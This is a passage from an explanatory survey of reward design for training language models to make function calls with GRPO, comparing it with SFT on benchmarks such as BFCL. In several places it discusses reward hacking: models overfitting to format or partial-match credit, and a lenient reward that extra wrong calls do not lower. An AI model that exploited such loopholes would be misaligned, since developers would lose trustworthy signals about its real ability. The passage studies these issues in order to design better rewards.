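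Because of the same division, the range from −3 to 3 matters only when some rollouts have a faulty format. In that case, it makes correctness count for up to six times as much as format. Otherwise the range has no effect, because adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. All four rollouts here have the right format, so the unscaled sums of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0 would give the same advantages.

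Adding the two rewards before computing the advantage can also give rollouts with different faults the same advantage. With a four-argument tool, for example, a perfect call without a rationale and a well-formatted call with one wrong value both score 3. *GDPO* (2026) compares the format scores and the correctness scores separately before combining them. In a rerun of Qian and colleagues' set-up, both rewards ended higher with this method than with ordinary GRPO.

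### What the score leaves out

Neither reward looks at what the rationale says. Suppose one rollout contains this rationale:

> San Francisco is in California, where people use fahrenheit, so I will ask for fahrenheit.

Another contains this one:

> San Francisco is in California. The user is probably visiting from Europe, so I will ask for celsius.

If both rollouts then make the correct call, with `unit="fahrenheit"`, both get the full reward and the same advantage. The update therefore reinforces the second rationale even though the call contradicts it.

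Two outputs that Zhang and colleagues print from their trained model show how loosely a rationale can be related to its call. In one, a user wants a hair stylist in Lafayette, Louisiana. The rationale names the tool and mentions "the required city parameter", and the call gives the city as "Lafayette, LA". The rationale doesn't explain the abbreviation, which is the one detail the model had to work out, but explaining it would not have raised the reward.

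The mismatch is clearer in the other output. A drone flies from (5, 7) to (10, 15) and then to (20, 25), and the user wants the total distance. The plan in the rationale is correct: compute the distance between each pair of points. But the first call passes the starting point's coordinates, 5 and 7, to a function that measures distance from the origin, when it should pass the differences between the two points' coordinates, 5 and 8. The second call makes the same mistake. A program that matches calls can mark both wrong, but it can't detect that the plan was right. Under GRPO, a low score would make the correct plan less probable along with the faulty calls.

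That happens because every token in a rollout shares one advantage. The reward depends only on the call and the tags, but in the earlier illustration the rationale makes up about 86% of the text that the update reinforces or discourages. Under the binary reward, the rollout with the missing state has a negative advantage, so the update also discourages the correct unit in its call.

Over many rollouts, some of these errors cancel. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so a sentence that appears in every rollout gains about as much from the good ones as it loses from the bad ones. A sentence becomes more probable when it appears mostly alongside good calls. "The location must have the form 'City, State'" could become more common because writing it makes the model more likely to include the state. But a stock phrase that has no effect on the call could also become more common if it happened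 to appear in the better rollouts. In both cases, GRPO makes the sentence more probable because it correlates with good calls, and cannot test whether the sentence influenced them.

### Scoring only the final result

A call-level reward needs a reference call, and for some tools there is no sensible way to choose one. Many web searches can turn up the same fact, and many programs can solve the same equation. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only an outcome reward to train a model to use a search engine, so its training data needs only questions and answers.

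Each rollout in this set-up is a full attempt at the question. The model reasons and writes a search query between tags. The software pauses the model, runs the search, inserts the retrieved passages, and lets the model continue. The model can search again until it gives an answer or reaches a limit on its actions. A program then compares the final answer with the stored one and gives a reward for an exact match. The model gets no separate reward for its queries. There is also no format reward, because the model already followed the required structure well.

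*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to mathematics problems with a code interpreter. A correct final answer earns 1 and any other answer earns −1. The team gives no separate reward for code that runs, partly to leave less room for reward hacking. When the code fails, the model receives the error message and can fix the code and try again. If the final answer is right, the failed attempt doesn't reduce the reward, whereas a reward that compared each call with a reference would count it as wrong. The team still begins with imitation, fine-tuning the model on written solutions in which code has replaced some of the hand calculations.

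Full rollouts contain text that the model didn't write, such as search results and error messages. Both teams leave these tokens out of the update, since training on them would also change how likely the model is to write such text itself. The single-step method avoids this problem because the tool results are part of the prompt.

Outcome rewards spread the credit even more widely than call-level rewards do. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the question about San Francisco and Sydney:

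| What the model does | Final answer | Outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes both calls correctly and compares the temperatures | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Makes both calls correctly but misreads a temperature | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Makes no calls and guesses | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Makes no calls and guesses | Wrong | 0 | −1 |

GRPO discourages two correct calls in the second attempt and encourages a lucky guess in the third. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* describes the first problem as a "gradient conflict", in which a wrong final answer can penalize correct calls. A call-level reward would give full marks to both calls in the second attempt. Over many groups, GRPO should still favor calling the tool over guessing if calling it leads to the right answer more often. But this advantage shrinks when there are fewer possible answers, because guesses succeed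 more often.

Training with an outcome reward can also give different tokens in a rollout different advantages. Feng and colleagues use an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and Jin and colleagues test it alongside GRPO. PPO normally trains an additional model to estimate the reward expected from each point in the rollout. If the estimate is good, a misread temperature lowers the expected reward at that point, and the earlier calls are penalized less. Training the additional model takes more computation, which GRPO was designed to avoid.

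Some newer methods combine the two kinds of reward. *PACT* (2026) compares the calls in a full rollout with a list of reference calls and also scores the final answer. It averages an advantage for each turn with an advantage for the whole rollout and applies the result to each token in that turn, so a correct call can keep some credit when the answer is wrong. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) runs the calls on live services to check that they work. It also compares the calls and their order with a reference workflow, and deducts credit for too many calls. These methods give more precise feedback than an outcome reward, but a person or teacher model must again supply the correct calls in advance.

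## Partial credit or all-or-nothing rewards

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether partial credit produces better function calls. Qian and colleagues found that models generally did better the more finely the reward divided a call into parts, while Zhang and colleagues got their best results by rewarding only complete success.

### What each team compared

Qian and colleagues merged the parts of their graded reward in stages, until the model earned correctness credit only if its whole set of calls matched the reference. The table gives overall BFCL scores in percent.

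| What earns correctness credit | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlap in names, and each correct value (original) | 46.20 | 52.98 | 44.10 |
| Complete sets of names, and each correct value | 40.71 | 52.06 | 39.82 |
| The tool names, and each call's arguments as a unit | 37.65 | 51.36 | 38.62 |
| Only the whole set of calls | 36.72 | 51.40 | 35.95 |

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with their binary reward, and the model scored 84.82% on BFCL's live and non-live calls. When they gave 0.2 for a correct format even if the call was wrong, the score was 83.74%. Adding another 0.2 for the right tool name lowered it to 82.58%. Most of the loss was on live requests, where the score fell from 80.38% to 76.61%.

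These experiments overlap less than their conclusions suggest. The coarsest reward in the table still comes with a separate format reward, so it is closer to the 83.74% version than to the binary one. Zhang and colleagues also never gave partial credit for arguments, which account for three of the four points in the graded reward for the San Francisco call. Partial credit could therefore help when it covers arguments, even if it does harm when it covers only the tool name.

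The effect of the format credit is also hard to interpret. If every rollout in a group has the right format, scores of 1 and 0.2 produce the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0. The drop from 84.82% to 83.74% must therefore come from groups that contained format errors or from chance differences between training runs.

### Where the losses fall

The coarsest reward lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on non-live calls only from 77.96% to 76.44%, but it lowered irrelevance detection from 56.44% to 12.24%. The model made a call almost every time, even when no tool fitted the request.

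This also explains most of its 19-point drop on live requests. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ToolSample*, count 882 irrelevance items among the 2,251 live ones. If accuracy on those items fell as far as the overall irrelevance score, they account for about 17 of the 19 points. Zhang and colleagues left irrelevance out of their scores, so they would not have seen this kind of loss.

For irrelevance detection, the training data may matter more than the reward. Qian and colleagues say their data did not explicitly include it. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a binary reward on 2,500 examples, a fifth of which had no suitable tool, and the model scored 98.51% on irrelevance.

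Llama-3.2-3B shows a different pattern. Its irrelevance score barely moved under the coarsest reward, but its accuracy on non-live calls fell from 74.38% to 52.00%, a drop that the choice of BFCL items can't explain.

A likelier explanation is that many of Llama-3.2-3B's groups contained no correct call and so gave it little to learn from. Before training, it got 17% of the non-live calls right in the tests by Qian and colleagues. If every training prompt were equally hard and the model succeeded at that rate, 46% of its groups of four rollouts would contain no correct call. The same estimate is 11% for Qwen2.5-3B, which lost little under the coarsest reward, and 1% for Qwen2.5-7B, the model Zhang and colleagues used.

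But the estimate for Qwen2.5-1.5B is 50%, and its calls were hardly worse. Its low starting score may partly reflect trouble with the output format, which the separate format reward could fix. Groups without a success therefore explain Llama's result better than Qwen2.5-1.5B's.

### Model size and amount of training

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues trained four models with both rewards on the same 2,500 examples, and got these overall BFCL scores:

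| Model | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.72 | 54.04 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.74 | 51.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.65 | 71.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.26 | 66.26 |

In the table, the binary reward did best on the smallest Qwen and worst on the largest, the opposite of what we would expect if only small models needed partial credit. Llama again did better with partial credit, though by much less than in the other team's experiment.

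Feng and colleagues checked the 7B result most directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 4,000-example mixture designed by Qian's team, with eight rollouts per prompt, and averaged the scores over five runs. With the graded reward, the model scored 56.96% on BFCL and 61.81% on API-Bank, compared with 53.91% and 60.47% with the binary reward. The two rewards tied at 73.39% on live requests, where Zhang's team had found the largest advantage for the binary reward. *MATCH* also reports a lead for the graded reward, but its binary scores are identical to Feng's in every category, so it isn't a separate confirmation.

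A larger group of rollouts should help the binary reward, because more attempts make at least one success more likely. But the binary reward did worse here with eight rollouts per prompt, and Zhang and colleagues used only five. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 1,024 prompts and Qian and colleagues used 512, but neither team varied the batch size while comparing rewards.

The amount of training differs much more. A full run by Zhang's team produces about 2.4 million rollouts, and one by Qian's team 240,000. With ten times as many rollouts, it matters less that a binary reward wastes the groups without a success. This would also explain why the binary reward did worse when Feng and colleagues used the smaller dataset. This is a conjecture, because no team here compared the two rewards at different amounts of training.

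### Whether partial credit led to reward hacking

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores under partial credit to reward hacking. They suggest that the model "may overfit to superficial cues", such as the format or a partial match, without getting the whole call right. They infer this from the final scores. To show it, they would need to find that, during training, calls with the right tool but wrong arguments became more common under partial credit than under the binary reward.

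The incentive for such hacking was also fairly weak. The four attempts at the San Francisco request were the correct call, the call without the state, the call without the state or unit, and the web search. With 0.2 for format and 0.2 for the tool name, they score 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The call without the state has an advantage of −0.33, so training still makes it less likely, but by less than the binary reward would. Partial credit encourages that mistake mainly in groups where no call is correct.

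Small partial credits could harm training even if the model doesn't exploit them. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards in a group, so a trivial difference in reward can produce as large an update as a major one. If all four calls in a group are wrong but two earn credit for the right tool name, the advantages are 1 and −1, the same as if two calls were correct and two incorrect. *CoRPO* (2025), which doesn't concern tool calls, found that a four-point reward scale trained a model better than a ten-point one. The average score on familiar tasks rose from 0.37 to 0.56, and the paper suggests that minor partial credits had weakened the learning signal.

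### Weighting format against correctness

Qian and colleagues also changed how much correctness counted relative to format while keeping all the partial credit. In one variant, the correctness reward ranged from −1 to 1 instead of −3 to 3, so that it had the same maximum as the format reward.

Two other variants changed the weights during training, on the theory that a model should learn the format first. One gave correctness a third of its usual weight for 30 steps, then restored the full weight and halved the format reward. The other started with the two rewards on equal scales and gradually adjusted them until the correctness reward had three times the range of the format reward.

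| Weighting | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.20 | 52.98 | 44.10 |
| Equal maximums | 39.47 | 51.76 | 42.47 |
| Abrupt change at step 30 | 38.85 | 50.66 | 41.33 |
| Gradual change | 45.71 | 53.81 | 46.85 |

Equal maximums lowered all three scores, most for Qwen2.5-1.5B. That model's irrelevance score fell to 16.44%, almost as low as under the coarsest reward, even though it still received partial credit for its calls. Many changes to the reward seem to weaken its ability to decline a call, so its 9.5-point loss in the granularity experiment is weaker evidence for partial credit than it first appears.

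Qian and colleagues conclude that reward weights should change smoothly, but Feng and colleagues changed them in three abrupt stages and still raised the BFCL score of Qwen2.5-7B from 56.96% to 59.95%. The stages emphasize format, then tool and argument names, then argument values. Feng's team chose the stage based on the model's rewards on recent batches, whereas Qian's team switched at a fixed step. An abrupt change may do little harm if the model is ready for it.

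### Changing how strict the reward is

If partial credit mainly helps a model that rarely succeeds, a developer could offer it early and then withdraw it. Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2025) do this in *Tool Zero* with a base model, which has had no instruction training. Early in training, a program splits the call and the reference into pieces at the punctuation, and the reward is the share of the reference's pieces that appear in the model's output, minus 0.5. Later, the call earns 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if not, with a penalty of 0.3 for each wrong argument value and a bonus of 0.3 for using several tools together correctly.

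The program blends the two rewards, giving the strict one this weight at training step *t*:

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.1(t-25)}}$$

The strict reward has about 8% of the weight at the start, half at step 25 and 92% at step 50. The San Francisco call without the state contains five of the reference's six pieces, so it scores 0.33 under the lenient reward and −0.3 under the strict one. Its blended reward therefore falls from 0.29 at the start to −0.25 by step 50.

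Zeng and colleagues got their best scores with a midpoint of 25, and scores fell when they moved it to 50 or later. They too suggest reward hacking as the reason, and they didn't measure it either. But their lenient reward does have an obvious loophole. The program divides by the number of pieces in the reference, so adding wrong calls to the right one doesn't lower the reward.

The full method scored 65.22% on BFCL with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 59.96% for ordinary GRPO. The change in strictness accounts for only part of that gain. The method also hides tool names during training, and Zeng and colleagues report that the penalty for wrong values and the bonus for using several tools contributed more.

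### Making credit depend on the right tool

Adding up partial credits can also reward a call to the wrong tool. Suppose the model should call `get_weather` but instead calls `get_forecast`, which takes the same arguments, with the correct city, state and unit. Under the graded formula as Qian and colleagues wrote it, this call earns three of the four points, as many as a call to the right tool that omits the state. Feng and colleagues' version gives this call no credit for its arguments.

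*ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) prevents the problem by multiplying the parts. Its correctness reward is the product of three numbers: 1 or 0 for whether every tool name is valid, the share of required tools that the model called, and the accuracy of the arguments. The reward is therefore zero if any of the three is zero. A call to `get_forecast` would earn nothing because the model never called the required tool. The call without the state would earn 0.5 if the program counts one of its two arguments as correct.

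Liu tested this on 500 private queries from a system for financial advisers, using Qwen3-14B after SFT. The model completed 88% of the tasks when the parts of the reward were multiplied, 80% when they were added, and 82% with a binary reward. The binary version also lacked separate rewards for efficiency and regulatory compliance, so the comparison between multiplying and adding is cleaner. SFT alone had already brought completion to 68%, which may be why the binary reward did no worse than the added one, since groups of eight rollouts would usually have included at least one success.

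*MATCH*, from September 2026, uses gates instead. A call earns 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if all its argument names are right, and the last 0.3 only if all the values are right too. The call without the state earns 0.7. This reward is coarser than the original graded one, since a call with one wrong value out of six scores the same as one with all six wrong.

The method also selects training examples according to the model's current ability. It estimates each example's difficulty from the rewards of recent rollouts, then trains on those near the average and on some of the hardest. The table gives overall scores for Qwen2.5-7B with each reward, with and without this selection.

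| Reward | BFCL, all examples | BFCL, selected | API-Bank, all examples | API-Bank, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 53.91 | 57.38 | 60.47 | 64.82 |
| Graded | 57.73 | 60.05 | 64.32 | 65.33 |
| Gated | 59.62 | 62.87 | 66.67 | 72.19 |

Selection improves results with the binary reward, as expected if groups with only successes or only failures are part of the problem. But on BFCL, the binary reward with selection still scores slightly below the graded reward without selection. The gated reward scores highest throughout, which is evidence against a simple rule that finer credit is better.

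### What happens to the near miss

The designs differ most clearly in how they treat the San Francisco call that omits only the state. The next table shows that call's advantage within the group of four attempts, assuming that all four have the right format and, for the strict part of the *Tool Zero* reward, that each wrong call has one wrong value.

| Reward | Advantage of the near miss |
|---|---|
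| Binary (Zhang and colleagues) | −0.58 |
| Credit for format and tool name (Zhang and colleagues) | −0.33 |
| Graded (Qian and colleagues) | 0.58 |
| Multiplied (Liu) | 0.30 |
| Gated (*MATCH*) | 0.47 |
| Changing strictness, at the start (Zeng and colleagues) | 0.54 |
| Changing strictness, at step 50 (Zeng and colleagues) | −0.52 |

Multiplying and gating still make the near miss more probable in this group, because they mainly target calls to the wrong tool. Like the graded reward, they make it less probable only when the model's other attempts raise the group's average above the near miss's score. The changing reward eventually makes the near miss less probable even in this group.

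Rewarding near misses early in training need not harm the final model, as long as the correct call always earns more. *MATCH* tested a reward that gave credit only for the tool name, so the call without the state scored as well as the correct one. The model trained with this reward scored 64.15% on API-Bank. Adding credit for argument names raised the score to 69.51%, and adding credit for their values raised it to 72.19%.

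## Which method produces more accurate function calls

In most published comparisons, reinforcement learning with a call-level reward gives more accurate function calls than SFT on the same requests. The margin ranges from nothing to about 22 percentage points. Qian et al., Zhang et al. and Cheng et al. each tested both methods, mostly on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Much of the variation in their results comes from how well the SFT models performed.

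### The same 4,000 examples

Qian and colleagues found the widest gaps. They trained two copies of each of four models on the same 4,000 examples, one with SFT and the other with GRPO and the graded reward. The rationales for the SFT copy came from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The GRPO copy had a *cold start*, meaning reinforcement learning began from the instruction-tuned model, with no SFT on tool traces first. The table gives overall BFCL scores in percent.

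| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.41 | 40.67 | 46.20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.04 | 41.97 | 52.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.97 | 36.53 | 58.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.09 | 44.16 | 44.10 |

GRPO's lead over SFT grows with the size of the Qwen model, from 5.5 points to 11.0 and then 21.9. It has no lead with Llama-3.2-3B, which did as well on BFCL with SFT as with cold-start GRPO, and slightly better, at 45.50%, with SFT followed by GRPO. The Llama results don't fit Qian and colleagues' claim, in the slides for their conference talk, that cold-start GRPO is the best method across benchmarks and models.

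Training Qwen2.5-7B with SFT lowered its overall score by 5.4 points, while training a separate copy with GRPO raised it by 16.4 points. The drop from SFT accounts for about a quarter of the gap between the two copies. SFT reduced accuracy on non-live calls from 66.02% to 45.15%. Multi-turn tasks, which make up about a third of the overall score, account for roughly 6 points of the gap.

The team blames overfitting for the weak SFT results. That may be right, but the paper lists the learning rate and number of passes only for reinforcement learning, so a reader can't tell whether SFT with a lower learning rate or fewer passes would have worked better.

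The gains over the untrained models partly reflect learning the required output format. SFT on only 400 examples raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 19.41% to 40.21% and Llama-3.2-3B from 22.09% to 41.22%. Ten times as many examples added only 0.5 and 2.9 points, respectively. Both models were probably better at calling tools than their untrained scores suggest, and a few hundred teacher traces were enough to elicit that ability.

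Two results in this experiment look like a copying error. After SFT on 400 examples, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same overall score, 34.08%, and the same figures in every category but one, where they differ by five points. The shared figures probably belong to the 7B model, because their irrelevance score of 8.11% is much closer to what the 7B model scored after further training with GRPO (14.19%) than to what the 3B model scored (71.76%). The 4,000-example comparison doesn't depend on these results.

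The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also affects accuracy. When Qian and colleagues kept the graded reward but replaced GRPO with PPO, also from a cold start, SFT scored higher than PPO on two of the four models. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 38.32% with PPO and 40.67% with SFT, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 42.98% with PPO and 44.16% with SFT.

### Tests further from the training data

Qian and colleagues also tested the models on API-Bank and on Bamboogle, a set of multi-step questions. On Bamboogle, the model can search the web and only its final answer counts, so the test measures whether training on single calls helps a model reach a correct answer when nobody has specified the calls in advance.

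| Model | API-Bank: untrained | SFT | GRPO | Bamboogle: untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.65 | 47.07 | 63.15 | 20.8 | 23.2 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.59 | 50.92 | 67.00 | 52.0 | 49.6 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.48 | 47.07 | 64.66 | 69.6 | 30.4 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.54 | 43.89 | 59.13 | 34.4 | 48.8 | 52.0 |

GRPO beats SFT in all eight comparisons. For Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO gave no gain over SFT on BFCL but gives a 15-point gain on API-Bank. This is the best evidence in the paper that models trained with reinforcement learning do better on unfamiliar tasks.

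But with the 7B model, GRPO's lead again depends heavily on the SFT baseline. GRPO beat SFT by 41.6 points on Bamboogle, but SFT had lowered the untrained model's score by 39.2 points, while GRPO raised it by only 2.4. All the Bamboogle scores are multiples of 0.8%, which fits a test of 125 questions, so GRPO's gain amounts to three questions. On API-Bank's hardest level, GRPO lowered the 7B model's score from 44.27% to 38.17%.

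The paper's abstract reports an overall advantage of 15% over SFT. This matches the average difference across the four models and three benchmarks, which is 15 percentage points. The average is 9.6 points on BFCL, 16.2 on API-Bank and 19.0 on Bamboogle. Without Qwen2.5-7B, the model that SFT harmed most, the overall average falls to about 11 points.

### A much smaller gap

Zhang and colleagues built a stronger SFT baseline. They gave DeepSeek-R1 single-turn ToolACE requests, with the same prompt they later used to train and test the student. They discarded every response with a faulty format or an incorrect call, which left 5,518 traces. The student was a Qwen2.5-Instruct model, probably the 7B version they used for most of their experiments. The table gives the average of its scores on BFCL's non-live and live calls.

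| Training | Half the examples | All the examples |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on calls only | 81.02 | 81.47 |
| SFT on rationales and calls | 81.50 | 82.71 |
| SFT with half, then RL with half | – | 83.17 |
| RL only | 83.01 | 83.24 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) leads supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with rationales by 0.53 points, about a fortieth of the gap that Qian and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-7B. On live requests the lead is 0.37 points, or about five of the roughly 1,370 live requests in BFCL that need a call. RL alone leads SFT followed by RL by only 0.07 points, which is too small a difference to rank the two methods, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL alone performs better than any combination with SFT.

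Adding rationales to SFT raised the score by 1.24 points when the student trained on all the examples. The team describes this as a limited benefit, but it is more than twice the 0.53 points that the student gained from RL over SFT with rationales. That smaller gain is a weak argument for switching to RL if 1.24 points is too little to justify distilling rationales.

The strongest evidence for RL in this experiment is that it scored slightly higher with half the examples than SFT did with all of them.

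Filtering may explain why SFT did so well here. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80.88% on the same test, 1.8 points below the student trained on its rationales and calls. The team checked the teacher's calls against references and kept only the correct ones, so the student had no wrong calls to copy. An RL reward checks the student's own calls in much the same way, so this SFT baseline already benefited from a verifiable reward, although it was applied only once and to the teacher's output. Qian and colleagues describe no such filter for their DeepSeek-R1 rationales.

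Zhang and colleagues also compare their RL model with public SFT models trained on the same datasets. The RL model scored 6.4 points higher than an 8B xLAM model when it trained only on xLAM's data, and 1.1 points higher than ToolACE-8B when it trained only on ToolACE's. But ToolACE-8B is based on Llama-3.1-8B, whereas the RL model is based on Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhang and colleagues applied their RL method to Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 88.1% on non-live calls and 76.2% on live ones, an average of about 82.2%. ToolACE-8B averaged 82.57%, so the RL model had no lead over it when both used the same base model.

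### Better calls or better refusals

Cheng and colleagues tested SFT alongside the binary and graded rewards. The SFT models trained on the same 2,500 ToolACE examples as the others, and GPT-4o wrote the rationales. The table gives each model's overall score in percent.

| Model and test | Untrained | SFT | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BFCL | 48.83 | 47.14 | 56.72 | 54.04 |
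| Qwen2.5-3B, BFCL | 52.68 | 51.76 | 56.74 | 51.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BFCL | 66.47 | 67.96 | 70.65 | 71.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, BFCL | 37.59 | 56.41 | 64.26 | 66.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ACEBench | 29.07 | 33.43 | 45.27 | 55.43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ACEBench | 55.67 | 45.73 | 43.17 | 61.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ACEBench | 61.77 | 73.27 | 73.90 | 76.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ACEBench | 25.43 | 51.93 | 69.83 | 64.23 |

Reinforcement learning beats SFT in 14 of the 16 comparisons. However, irrelevance detection counts for a third of each overall score, so a model can score much higher by learning when not to make a call, even if its calls are no more accurate.

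The next table excludes irrelevance. For BFCL, it averages the scores on non-live and live calls. For ACEBench, it averages the scores on "atom" items, which test particular types of argument, and single-turn items, which can require several calls.

| Model and test | Untrained | SFT | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BFCL | 33.9 | 33.6 | 35.8 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, BFCL | 32.8 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 27.8 |
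| Qwen2.5-7B, BFCL | 55.8 | 54.2 | 57.6 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, BFCL | 29.3 | 46.8 | 51.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ACEBench | 28.6 | 42.2 | 28.9 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ACEBench | 38.5 | 46.6 | 34.8 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ACEBench | 48.7 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ACEBench | 31.2 | 50.9 | 59.8 | 52.4 |

For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, reinforcement learning still does better than SFT, apart from one tie. For the two smaller Qwen models, SFT matches or beats reinforcement learning in seven of eight comparisons. With Qwen2.5-3B on BFCL, for example, training with the binary reward scores 5 points higher than SFT overall, and the whole difference comes from irrelevance detection.

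ACEBench magnifies this effect because its irrelevance part is small but counts as much in the overall average as the much larger atom part. The irrelevance scores are all multiples of 2%, which fits 50 requests, while the scores on the other parts fit 300 atom items and 200 single-turn ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 22 points higher overall with the graded reward than with SFT, but the lead would be less than 3 points if every request counted equally.

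Declining a call when no tool fits is a valuable skill, and SFT taught it badly here, so these gains matter. A developer whose users mostly make requests the tools can handle would notice a much smaller difference.

The small Qwen models' scores hardly changed under any method, which suggests that something else held them down, perhaps the test's output format. Qwen2.5-3B got between 28% and 32% of BFCL's non-live calls right both untrained and after SFT or GRPO. With the prompt that Qian and colleagues used, GRPO raised the same model's score from 43% to 82%, though the training data differed as well as the prompts.

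The SFT models in this experiment trained only briefly, making two passes over 2,500 examples in batches of 512, or about ten updates to the weights. The GRPO models made nine passes in 36 steps, each of which the training software divides into four smaller updates. The learning rate for SFT was ten times as high, which partly makes up for the difference. Still, these results show what a short round of SFT achieves, and longer training might have improved the SFT models or made them overfit.

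### Whether to start with SFT

A developer can also use both methods, running SFT first and then GRPO. The Qwen models that Qian and colleagues trained this way scored lower on BFCL than those trained with GRPO from a cold start. With all 4,000 examples used in both stages, Qwen2.5-3B scored 47.82%, compared with 52.98% from a cold start, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.18%, compared with 58.38%.

The training curves are consistent with the team's view that SFT made the models overfit to the training data. During GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B earned higher rewards on the training requests if it had been through SFT first, but it scored lower on the benchmarks than when trained with GRPO alone.

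Cheng and colleagues found the opposite with their method, which starts with SFT and then uses a reward based partly on the quality of the rationale. When they skipped SFT, BFCL scores fell from 72.21% to 66.00% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 72.14% to 68.91% for Qwen2.5-7B. ACEBench scores fell by 5.6 and 2.2 points, respectively. They argue that small models first need SFT to learn the output format. They don't specify whether the models trained with the ordinary binary and graded rewards also started with SFT.

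The two findings may be compatible. If the SFT stage was as short as the one for their SFT baseline, it may have taught the models the format and ended before they overfitted. None of the three papers tests this explanation by varying only the length of the SFT stage. Varying the number of examples gave mixed results. In the experiments by Qian and colleagues, starting from 400 examples instead of 4,000 helped Qwen2.5-7B but hurt the other three models on BFCL.

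### How much the test set-up matters

Differences of a point or two are hard to interpret because small changes in how a team runs a benchmark can change the score by more than that. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured several of these effects on BFCL in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*. Cheng Qian, the first author of *ToolRL*, is also an author of this study.

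The team first tested five models without further training, using ten random seeds. A seed fixes a program's random choices, such as which token to sample when several are plausible. Scores on single-turn requests hardly changed between seeds, but multi-turn scores varied by up to about 3 points. An early difference can change the next call and everything after it. Liu and colleagues point out that *ToolRL* and *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* both report results from a single run.

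The other changes also had large effects on multi-turn scores:

| Change to the test | Effect on the multi-turn score |
|---|---|
| Presenting the history as separate chat messages instead of one block of text | +6 to 8 points |
| Keeping the model's earlier rationales in the history | +2 to 5 points |
| Adding a few instructions to the system prompt (Qwen3-4B) | +14.5 points |

The system prompt is the standing text that tells a model how to behave. Qwen3-4B scored 22.7% on multi-turn tasks with BFCL's default prompt and 37.2% with the stronger prompt. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 39.4%. A few sentences of instruction therefore improved the score by more than six times as much as the training did. In a comparison between a trained model with the stronger prompt and an untrained model with the default, most of the apparent benefit of training would come from the prompt.

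These effects don't overturn the comparisons between SFT and RL, because each team tested its models under the same conditions. Qian and colleagues put the history into one block of text for every model, though that layout did worse in the later study. A gap of 11 or 22 points is also too large for seeds alone to explain. Randomness might explain the 0.53-point gap in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Single-turn scores are fairly stable across test seeds, but training the same model twice can also produce different results, and the team reports only one score for each method.

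Their paper contains a clearer sign of how much the set-up can affect scores. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 76.95% in one table and 67.54% in another. That 9.41-point difference is more than five times the spread between the methods when they used all the examples.

### The cost of each method

All three teams used about the same number of requests for SFT and reinforcement learning, but not the same amount of computation. In the GRPO runs by Qian and colleagues, the model wrote 60 attempts at each example during training, while the SFT copy trained on one teacher trace per example.

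Much of the extra computation does not improve the model. In runs by Liu and colleagues, up to 80% of prompts produced a group of rollouts with equal rewards, usually because every call was already correct. Updating the weights took three to five times as much computation as generating the rollouts. The team then temporarily skipped prompts that the model had recently solved every time and updated on only the most contrasting rollouts. Training reached similar accuracy 1.7 times as fast on single-turn data and 2.6 times as fast on multi-turn data.

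SFT might compare more favorably if both methods used equal computation. A developer could use the extra computation for several correct teacher traces per request, or for more requests. But teacher traces can cost money and may be subject to the teacher's terms of use, while GRPO needs only the reference calls.

### Newer models have less to gain on simple calls

Zhang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning (RL) produced small gains in the 0.5B and 1.5B versions of Qwen2.5 and much larger gains in bigger versions, up to 14B. This agrees with Qian and colleagues, who found that RL's lead over SFT grew from 1.5B to 7B. But Zhang's experiment across sizes compares RL only with untrained models, so it doesn't show whether the lead over SFT keeps growing above 7B.

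Newer models also start out more accurate. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B got 88.5% of non-live calls and 79.3% of live calls right before any further training. Those scores are within about a point of the larger Qwen2.5-7B's after the full RL training by Zhang and colleagues. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 700 single-turn examples, its scores rose by only 1.0 and 0.6 points.

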